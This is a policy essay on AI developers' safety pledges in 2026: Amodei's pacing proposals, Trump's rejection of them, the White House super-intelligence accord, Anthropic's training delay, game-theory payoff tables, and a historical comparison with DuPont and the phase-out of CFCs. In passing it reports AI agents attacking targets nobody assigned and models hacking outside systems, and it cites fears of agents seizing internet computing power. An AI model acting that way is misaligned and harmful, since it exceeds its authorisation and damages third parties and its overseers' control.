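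By early September, Anthropic had made some temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than occasional decisions by individual companies.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown many AI agents working together against targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over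 much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
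- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to how anyone would verify it.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not want to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers could now study real examples of deception and other misbehaviour in existing models.

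Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, responded favourably. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, described the call as gaining support from the heads of some of the world's largest AI companies. But supporting a slowdown is much easier than committing to one. In the three-step plan, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, who can help verify a slowdown but do not cause one. Amodei asked for the limits on progress but did not promise that Anthropic would observe them unless other companies did too.

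Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could help the leader keep its position. That is a reason to prefer limits set and checked by someone other than the leading company, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was insincere.

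### Trump's answer

Trump rejected the slowdown within two days, while visiting his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that he also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen. He said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" instead of new safeguards, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

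Trump's main argument against a slowdown was about China. He saw leadership in AI as central to competition between the two countries and light regulation as the way to keep that lead, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Congress was divided and inactive, so the companies could not easily get from legislators what the president had refused.

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were free to slow down but should not expect a waiver from antitrust law. Each company could therefore delay its own models and take the commercial loss, but the companies would have no protection for the joint limits in the second step of Amodei's plan. Amodei had acknowledged that some forms of coordination in that step were legally difficult and would need government support.

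Trump had not forbidden anything. A government can therefore obstruct a joint slowdown by declining to remove the legal risk of acting together, without opposing any individual company's decision to be careful.

China was following its own course on AI governance, and Garekar thought global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. But the argument for a joint pause had reached Chinese readers interested in the subject. Fudan University in Shanghai published a summary of a report that rejected a pause by one laboratory, because that laboratory would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. The report called for frontier developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification.

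Washington and Beijing agreed on a narrower measure that September. During a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later praised. A hotline can help two governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either country's companies develop AI.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the term his administration now uses for AI.) Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the Seoul commitments, were not among the six.

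The accord asks companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
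2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties.

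Trump called the accord "morally binding", which ordinarily means that a company that broke it would be doing wrong, but not that anyone could punish it. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could respond. He did not mention the FTC, the agency best placed to act against a company that falsely told customers it was complying.

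The accord overlaps with what Amodei had requested, but it leaves out the slowdown.

| | Amodei's September proposal | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators inside each company, with continuing access | An external auditor or evaluator |
| Common standards | Yes | Regular meetings to develop them |
| Limits on the rate of progress | Yes, agreed between companies with government support | None |
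| Agreement with other countries | Yes, where verification is possible | None |
| Compulsory? | Governments should require the outside evaluators | No, though later laws are possible |

The participants also disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it a start. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) took this to mean that Sacks considered the work finished. According to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Vice President Vance presented the accord as reflecting the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

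On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report suggests a possible weakness in the first two layers, because an internal team can find a problem without having the power to make executives deal with it. The external auditor and the board committee are supposed to supply that pressure, so the accord depends heavily on their independence.

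The original text had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December after a meeting between the six companies and its AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold its first board committee review. These dates will make it possible to check whether a company has done anything, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

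It also matters who does the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that the deal had a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Her question is fair, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because her company sells AI assessments. The Global Network Initiative at least has a pool of accredited assessors, but even there the assessed company has considerable influence over the result.

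The accord is a comparison case because the home government endorsed it and helped write it. It gives the administration some leverage that the Seoul commitments do not. The task force's vice-chairs include Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. A company may find it awkward to miss a deadline it agreed on with officials who can investigate it or buy from its competitors. But this leverage depends on those officials wanting to enforce a promise that the president described as self-policing.

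### When Washington is more cautious

Despite the dispute over pacing, American developers do not always want more caution than their government does. In June 2026, export controls made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had judged safe enough to launch.

That intervention was much more forceful than anything the companies later promised. The administration did not need Anthropic's consent or wait for competitors to accept similar limits, and it withdrew two of the most capable American models despite its commitment to winning the race with China.

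The government and the companies were worried about different stages of AI development. Export controls restrict who can use a finished model, which suits an administration that fears a weakness in the model's safeguards will help foreign attackers. They do much less to restrict a developer's internal use of a model to build the next one, which is the process Amodei wanted to slow. An official can consistently support restrictions on a dangerous product while opposing limits on the research behind it.

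The June restrictions also complicate the companies' claim that government inaction leaves them no choice. Washington can hold back a model and has done so. But a company planning a costly safety measure cannot predict whether the government will impose the same restraint on its competitors.

### The November delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and control the overall pace of frontier development. He still considered a complete halt impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised in September.

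This time Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

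As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more powerful. The wait is meant to interrupt the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and to leave time to look for problems first. Staff can continue their research with the previous model, so Anthropic loses only what the new model would have added during those 14 days.

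These measures are a strict case because Anthropic adopted them to reduce a danger that crosses borders, after the president had rejected a slowdown. The case is mild, though, because he had rejected the general idea rather than this particular delay, and Sacks had said that companies could slow down on their own.

The training delay probably had very little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of its length.

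A long delay to one training run can have such a small effect because the run is only one part of AI progress. Anthropic's researchers could keep improving their methods in smaller experiments and have better methods ready when training began. Other companies' schedules did not depend on Anthropic's. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how much progress comes from large training runs, how much comes from research that continues during the delay, and how close competitors are. If a delayed company were far ahead of everyone else, or if its smaller experiments stopped too, the same six weeks would matter more.

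The estimate of three extra days measures when dangerous capabilities arrive and doesn't account for how prepared anyone is for them. Six weeks of security work could be more valuable than that figure suggests if it prevented the theft of a model or fixed a serious fault in its training. The delay may therefore have been a sensible precaution for Anthropic's next model but done almost nothing to slow frontier development, which Amodei had asked the industry to do.

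### Why promise to slow down only if others do?

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each outcome is worth to each company, with A's result first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In July, Axios called the developers' position a prisoner's dilemma. In an example with two developers, A and B, if B slows down, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down too. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together.

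An unconditional promise to slow down would hurt A, because B could race and get 4 while A got 1. If A promises to slow down only if B does, and each can verify what the other is doing, A gets 3 when B agrees and 2 when B refuses, so it never does worse than it would have without the promise. A sincere company has good reason to make such an offer, but so does a company that expects its rival to refuse, because it loses nothing if the rival does.

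The bargain depends on each company being able to verify that the other has slowed down. If A could secretly race after B had slowed down, A would get a payoff of 4, and B would be foolish to trust it. The best argument for embedded evaluators is that they could tell each company whether the other was keeping its side of the bargain, even though they do not slow anything themselves.

Fear of a disaster can change A's choice. Suppose A believes that racing while B slows down adds a probability *p* of a disaster that would lower its payoff by *L*, beyond any risk already included in the table. Racing is then worth 4 − *pL* to A, so it prefers to slow down with B if *pL* is greater than 1. If the added probability is 10 per cent, *L* would have to be more than 10, over three times what a joint slowdown is worth to A. Amodei and Trump disagree partly about the size of these numbers. Even a frightened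 company may still race if it expects B to race, because slowing down alone leaves it behind without removing the danger that B creates.

A government can solve this problem by changing the payoffs. In the original table, a penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. The administration has proposed no such penalty, and without an antitrust waiver the companies also take a legal risk if they try to reach the top-left outcome by agreement. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change to the race could reduce the dangers.

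Trump's objection fits the same table if A is the American industry and B is China's. A law that slowed only American companies could leave the United States with the 1 in that table. Amodei's answer is to seek an agreement with China while keeping export controls on the technology China needs to catch up. A large American lead would make a modest slowdown less risky, but it might also give Beijing less reason to accept an agreement that preserved that lead.

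Companies can slow down by degrees, although the table presents the choice as all-or-nothing. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, without waiting for anyone else. A company can accept a short delay that barely changes its position, or one it needs anyway to fix its own systems. The table's reasoning applies more strongly to the long slowdown that Amodei thought might provide an extra year or two. Companies also have a huge financial incentive to race. Anthropic was planning to sell shares at a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

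Amodei has a more optimistic theory, which he calls a "race to the top": careful companies attract good employees and customers, so others copy them. In the table, this would raise the value of slowing down alone. There is some evidence for the theory, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. But a company gives up far less by publishing a framework than by delaying a product, so companies that adopted similar frameworks may not follow a competitor in slowing down.

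The starting point of a conditional pledge matters too. Under its old policy, Anthropic started with a pledge of strong future safeguards and could lower them if others did not keep up. Two companies with that rule would both keep their strong safeguards until a third company adopted weaker ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Two evenly matched companies with that rule could each wait indefinitely for the other to act. Anthropic has partly guarded against this by promising a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar, but a competitor still has to adopt them first.

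## Did corporate pledges lead or follow governments on the ozone layer?

Chemical companies faced a similar dilemma in the 1980s. A company that stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) on its own would lose customers to competitors and do little to protect the ozone layer. In 1987 governments addressed this problem with a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Six months later DuPont, an American company and the world's largest CFC producer, promised to go further than the treaty required.

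CFCs are cheap, non-toxic and very stable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. Because they are so stable, they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed this theory in 1974.

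The treaty committed its members to cut their production and imports of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's chronology, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Members also agreed that in 1992 they would freeze production of halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries had more time.

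### American companies and Washington

American companies went further than their government at some points and lagged behind it at others.

| Date | What the company did | The US government's position | Did the company go further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in aerosols | No federal ban until 1978 | Yes |
| 1975 | DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if research showed serious harm | Considering restrictions | No |
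| September 1986 | Producers and users accepted international limits | The EPA wanted deep cuts, and by November the US was seeking cuts of up to 95% | No |
| September 1987 | DuPont supported the treaty | Signed the treaty | No |
| 4 March 1988 | DuPont refused to stop production | Committed to a 50% cut | No |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont adopted the goal of a full phase-out | Committed to a 50% cut | Yes |
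| June 1990 | DuPont's target for ending production was 2000 | Agreed to a full phase-out by 2000 | No |
| About 1993 | DuPont planned to stop in 1994 | Asked DuPont to continue for another year | Yes |

S.C. Johnson, also known as Johnson Wax, announced its CFC pledge at a crowded news conference. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that other large companies followed, putting as much as 25 per cent of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Consumers were already turning against CFC sprays, and a dozen states were considering restrictions. S.C. Johnson also had less to lose than DuPont, because it sold household products and could switch to a different propellant. Its pledge is a comparison case here, because the federal government was moving in the same direction and had not rejected it.

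DuPont promised the same year to stop production, but only "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". The company would judge whether the research was credible and the threat significant, much as AI developers now judge whether a model has crossed their own thresholds. Meanwhile, DuPont told Congress that regulation could safely wait two or three years. When the EPA proposed wider restrictions in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist them.

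The industry made an important concession in September 1986, when the alliance accepted international controls, but it was still well behind its government. DuPont said that month that it was "prudent to limit world-wide emissions", but it still saw no immediate danger in current levels. EPA officials were already saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. In November the State Department set out the American aims. A White House memo in *330* (2024), a file of policy papers from the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, summarises them as a freeze followed by cuts that could reach 95 per cent.

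That government was divided. In the spring of 1987 some officials tried to weaken the American position and suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that American industry stayed out of this campaign. The same officials were trying to remove him, so he is not a neutral witness. But if he is right, the companies' earlier concession helped the treaty by depriving its opponents in Washington of an obvious ally. President Reagan eventually confirmed the stronger position.

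### Three weeks in March 1988

On 22 February 1988 three senators challenged DuPont to honour its 1970s promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that DuPont stood by the promise but that the evidence did not yet justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March he told the senators that the company would stop making CFCs, though the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* noted that he gave no date.

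On 15 March, between the two letters, an international scientific panel had reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. DuPont now said the treaty was too weak. By its own analysis, the rate of ozone destruction could more than double over the next century even if countries made the required cuts in five years instead of ten, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Hoffman and Wells write in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons* that early findings had suggested significant depletion while governments were still negotiating the treaty, but the negotiators had not taken them into account.

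The EPA issued rules in August to carry out the treaty's 50 per cent cut. Its head, Lee Thomas, first called for a complete phase-out in late September, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. So for six months, DuPont's stated goal was more ambitious than American policy. The episode is still a comparison case, because Thomas praised the company's announcement at once and no part of the government refused to support it.

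The nearest thing to a strict case came later and is much less well known. By 1993 DuPont was planning to stop making CFCs in 1994, a year before American rules required it. Carmakers had been slow to change their air conditioners, and about 140 million cars on American roads still needed CFCs for servicing, so the government asked DuPont to keep producing for another year. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, calls the request highly embarrassing for both sides, but the carmakers got their way. If DuPont's 1994 date counts as a pledge, its home government openly opposed it, though through a request rather than a threat.

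### ICI and Atochem

ICI in Britain and Atochem in France resisted limits on CFCs for longer, with their governments' support. The European Community, which negotiated for both countries, was the main opponent of a strong treaty. Company executives often served on official delegations, and Benedick says the American team came across an official European instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead.

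Britain argued against controls, and in 1985 it also stopped funding the Antarctic research that had discovered the "ozone hole", a severe seasonal loss of ozone over the continent. Benedick attributes the decision to political motives. American chemical manufacturers funded the research instead, hoping it would settle the question either way.

European producers eventually accepted a limit on world production, but only one that left room for growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Neither company had gone further than its government or faced pressure from it to do more.

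The 1970s help explain the difference between American and European companies. After the United States banned CFC propellants, DuPont and other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market. European companies could still sell CFCs for aerosols, so they had less reason to want new international rules. DuPont had already learned how much a ban in only one country could cost it.

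Europe and the United States later partly switched positions. ICI invested heavily in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine, while DuPont and Atochem also expanded production of HCFCs, which do contain chlorine. By the early 1990s most European governments, though not France's, wanted to end the use of HCFCs sooner than the United States did. Falkner attributes the change to the companies' different investments. On both continents, what governments considered reasonable was close to what their own producers were preparing to sell.

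### Why did DuPont change its mind?

Scientific evidence, the threat of regulation, profit and reputation could each explain why DuPont changed its position. Their importance differed between its decisions in 1986 and 1988.

DuPont said it had followed the science. In 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, concluded that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every assumption they tested. Production had started to grow again, so their finding was a real reason to support a cap. But the evidence was far from conclusive. In its statement that September, DuPont pointed out that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years, and scientists did not yet know what had caused the hole over Antarctica.

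The threat of regulation had grown more quickly. Steed and the head of the industry alliance both believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. A treaty would at least bind DuPont's foreign competitors too. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont also preferred a compromise among many countries to domestic rules that might require a faster phase-out.

DuPont's research spending fits this explanation. Falkner reports that the company spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, when it first faced restrictions. It withdrew funding in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation receded, and revived the programme in 1986. After the treaty, it committed more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

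The company's main obstacle was finding customers who would pay more, rather than making a technical breakthrough. A panel of experts that the EPA convened in early 1987 also found that the lack of a market for more expensive chemicals was delaying the substitutes, and that only worldwide regulation could create that market.

#### How much did DuPont expect to gain?

In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1988 it still supplied about a quarter of the world market, with annual sales of $600 million. But CFCs brought in only 2 per cent of the company's revenue, and profit margins were poor. Prices had barely risen in real terms for more than a decade.

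Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs. The company gave the EPA's panel lower figures. It told the panel that its replacement for CFC-12, a common refrigerant, would cost $2 to $4 a pound, roughly three to six times the original's price of about 70 cents. The replacement for CFC-11, used in foam, would cost about two to four times as much as the original. Refrigerator makers could tolerate such prices because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost, but makers of insulating foam were more worried.

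The new chemicals sold at a higher price, but profit did not necessarily rise as much, since they were harder to make and needed factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars. That expense also kept small competitors out. *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quoted a chemical analyst who expected the phase-out to be good business. Years later, *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quoted a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

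The producers' profits were uncertain. Electronics companies switched from CFC solvents to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards altogether, which destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Falkner concludes that the producers never found a solution that benefited everyone.

The CFC patents expired in the 1940s, according to the chronology in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998). That is too early to support another version of the profit story, that DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were expiring.

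#### What explains the timing?

Regulation and profit probably explain most of DuPont's 1986 decision. European producers had access to the same science and, in Maxwell and Briscoe's view, the same long-term commercial interest in substitutes. Yet they did not follow DuPont, and the clearest difference is that their governments were not threatening them with regulation.

Those explanations cannot easily account for DuPont's decision in March 1988 to phase out CFCs. The scientific evidence changed within three weeks, while the price of substitutes stayed the same. McFarland, the only industry member of the international panel, and Steed recommended a phase-out as soon as the report was public, and senior managers agreed within a week. One DuPont official later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week.

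That may be true, but the company had been preparing for a future without CFCs since 1986 and knew that the report would lead to stricter rules. Falkner points out that the report did not require any particular policy and DuPont could have continued to defend the treaty, as most companies that used CFCs did. The evidence therefore seems to have determined when DuPont acted, while its earlier commercial preparations made the decision affordable.

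Concern for its reputation affected how DuPont made the announcement. Its vice-president for external affairs warned colleagues that another producer might announce a withdrawal first, and wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. DuPont denied that the senators' letter had influenced it. However, when its representatives visited several senators to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter. The old promise was not legally enforceable, but it gave the senators a public standard to hold the company to.

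### Did the pledges move governments?

Officials could not easily tell whether industry could manage without CFCs, so it was useful to them when DuPont, the largest producer, indicated that it could. Thomas called DuPont's announcement "an unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. Falkner argues that the announcement changed the US negotiating position and made a complete phase-out a realistic subject for the next round of talks.

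The order of events is consistent with DuPont having caused the change, but doesn't prove it. The government and the company had both received the same scientific report. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone debate, also records that some members of Congress had called for new negotiations as early as November 1987. DuPont probably made a stricter policy easier to adopt, and perhaps sped it up, but the United States might well have adopted one anyway.

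In December 1988 a German parliamentary commission called for a 95 per cent cut in CFCs, and Hoechst, the country's largest producer, responded by supporting an eventual phase-out. The following April it set a target of 1995. Hoechst helped to persuade the German government, which then adopted a plan for a 95 per cent cut by 1995 and pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster.

The companies that used CFCs may have been just as important. World consumption of CFC-113, the main solvent in electronics, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, though experts had thought it one of the hardest CFCs to replace. The US government had been part of the obstacle, because the Defense Department required suppliers to clean circuit boards with CFC-113. The IPCC's *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* describes how the department later changed the rule to specify how clean a board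 had to be and let suppliers choose the method.

Companies could also slow governments down. In January 1990, DuPont testified that ending CFC use by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such industry predictions. At the London talks that June, the European Community proposed a 1997 deadline, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000. DuPont doubted that 1997 was possible, and governments settled on 2000.

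But by 1991, DuPont executives were encouraging the EPA to move faster, and in 1992 treaty members moved the phase-out deadline up to 1996. The IPCC, the UN's climate science body, found that the whole phase-out was quicker and cheaper than negotiators had expected, so DuPont's 1988 promise was a better guide to what industry could do than its 1990 warning.

The ozone pledges had a more plausible way to influence policy than the Christchurch Call, which the United States joined only after a change of president. They gave officials new information about cost and technology. The effect was strongest when a government already wanted to act but was unsure how far it could go. Nothing in the record suggests that a company's promise changed the mind of a government that opposed controls in principle.

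### The Vietnam pledge

In the 1990s, more than 40 multinational companies from eight countries promised not to increase Vietnam's dependence on ozone-depleting substances. They included Hitachi, Honeywell, British Petroleum and the engineering group Asea Brown Boveri. Benedick describes the project as an effort to help Vietnam phase out CFCs.

The danger was that foreign investors would install old equipment in developing countries just as they were replacing it at home. By 1993 consumption of the controlled chemicals in the treaty's developing member countries had risen by 54 per cent overall, according to UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Vietnam attended that meeting as a non-member and joined the treaty in 1994. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop using CFCs (United Nations, 1995), so the companies were promising to avoid the chemicals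 many years before their host country had to.

Vietnam ended its use of CFCs by 2010, according to the Ministry of Agriculture and Environment's *Vietnam eliminates approximately 240 million tons of CO₂ equivalent* (2025). But the treaty also required this, and UNEP reports that the treaty's fund has approved about $31 million for Vietnam's work on all controlled substances. The national result can't show how much the pledge contributed, because that depends on what equipment each company installed and what it would have installed without the pledge.

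Hitachi, Matsushita, Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba made a similar but narrower promise in Thailand, where they agreed with the government to speed up the switch to CFC-free refrigerators. Fujimoto and Andersen, in *CFC-free Refrigerators in Thailand*, stress how closely these competitors had to cooperate. Because the promise covered only a few manufacturers and one product, it was much easier to see whether the companies had kept it.

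Both are comparison cases because the companies' home governments generally supported the treaty's goals. The companies went further than a host government required, which is easier than defying their own government. They also had the newer technology already or were developing it for their home markets.

### When could other pledges work this way?

DuPont could stop selling CFCs without leaving the refrigeration business. But an AI developer that withholds a dangerous model usually has no safer model that is equally capable to offer instead, so keeping its pledge means giving up revenue. A company is more likely to make a pledge like DuPont's if it can sell its customers a substitute, and most likely if regulation would make the substitute more profitable.

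Frontier AI, like the CFC industry, has few producers. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, so one company's change of position could alter the negotiations. The producers also had different interests. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance between DuPont and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and suggest that regulators look for companies that would gain from stricter rules. They doubted that climate policy could rely on this approach, because the costs of cutting emissions fall heavily on particular industries.

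The treaty also protected compliant companies by restricting members' CFC trade with countries that had not joined, which made it harder for producers to escape the rules by moving abroad. The restrictions were not enough to bring in China and India, which joined only after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries. AI developers that slow down have no comparable protection from foreign competitors that don't.

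It is much easier to hold a company to a conditional promise when outsiders can measure the condition. Scientists could measure ozone, and DuPont's own researcher helped to assess the measurements, so when the company's condition for stopping production was met, its chairman could no longer plausibly deny that it had been. AI developers' promises depend on tests whose results are often open to dispute, as those of Anthropic's biological tests were.

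## What does a pledge reveal when the home government will not back it?

Outsiders often cannot check whether a company is keeping a safety pledge, so they have to guess, partly from the fact that it signed. Signing may prove very little. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can punish a false one. Cheap talk can still be useful when the speaker has no reason to lie, as when a driver signals a left turn. But a careless company wants people to think it is careful, and it can sign the same text as a careful one.

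In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used education to explain how a difficult act can solve this problem. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but suppose productive people find it easier to complete a degree. If the degree is hard enough, only they will think it worth the effort, so employers can infer productivity from it even if the course taught nothing useful. A costly signal reveals a company's intentions in the same way, because a company without those intentions would find it too expensive.

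A home government that punishes companies for making a pledge may therefore make the pledge more believable, which is probably not what it wants.

### How hostility can separate careful companies from careless ones

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gains 10 if people believe its pledge. A careful company always keeps a pledge it signs, at a cost of 3, because it already does most of what it promises. A careless company would have to spend 12 to keep the pledge, more than the pledge is worth, so it would rather sign and cheat. It expects to lose 6 by cheating, for example because it has a 50 per cent chance of getting caught and losing 12.

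| Situation | Careful company | Careless company | Who signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostility from the home government | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Both |
| Hostility costs each signatory 5 | 10 − 3 − 5 = 2 | 10 − 6 − 5 = −1 | Only the careful company |
| Hostility costs each signatory 8 | 10 − 3 − 8 = −1 | 10 − 6 − 8 = −4 | Neither |
| Hostility costs 5, and the government forces a breach half the time | 5 − 3 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 6 − 5 = −6 | Neither |

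Without hostility, both companies sign, so outsiders can't tell them apart. If the harm from hostility is between 4 and 7, only the careful company signs, so outsiders can tell that it is careful. Above 7, neither company signs, and outsiders again can't tell them apart.

In the last row, the government can also make a company break its pledge, perhaps with a secret order or a threat. If people expect this to happen half the time, the pledge is worth only 5 to the careful company, which would lose 3 by signing. It has to pay for its safeguards in advance, even if the government later overrides them. If it could save that money whenever the government intervened, it would still lose 1.5.

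A home government's hostility to a pledge can make outsiders more confident that the company means it but less confident that the company will deliver. When Anthropic gave up Pentagon business to keep two limits on the use of its models, outsiders had good reason to believe it cared about those limits. They also learned how much pressure the government was willing to apply.

### Where the example fails

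The example assumes that people take every signature at face value. If they know that careless companies sign too, they will discount signatures. Suppose a signature is worth 10 multiplied by the probability that a signatory is careful. Without hostility, a careless company then gains by signing only if that probability is above 60 per cent. If half of all companies are careful, two-thirds of the careless ones will sign, because 60 per cent of signatories are then careful and another careless company would gain nothing by signing. A signature would then be weak evidence, raising the probability that a company is careful from 50 to 60 per cent.

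The example also depends heavily on the penalty for cheating. If a cheat expects to lose only 1, then without hostility the careless company gains 9 from signing and the careful one gains 7. Hostility that reduces each company's gain by 5 no longer deters the careless company, and hostility that reduces it by 8 deters only the careful one. Once people noticed that only careless companies were signing, a signature would be worthless.

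A hostile home government may itself lower that penalty, since officials are unlikely to punish a company for breaking a promise they disliked. In the last row of the table, the careless company could also claim that officials forced it to break a pledge it never meant to keep. If that excuse halved its expected loss from 6 to 3, both companies would gain or lose the same amount at every level of hostility, and no amount of pressure could distinguish them.

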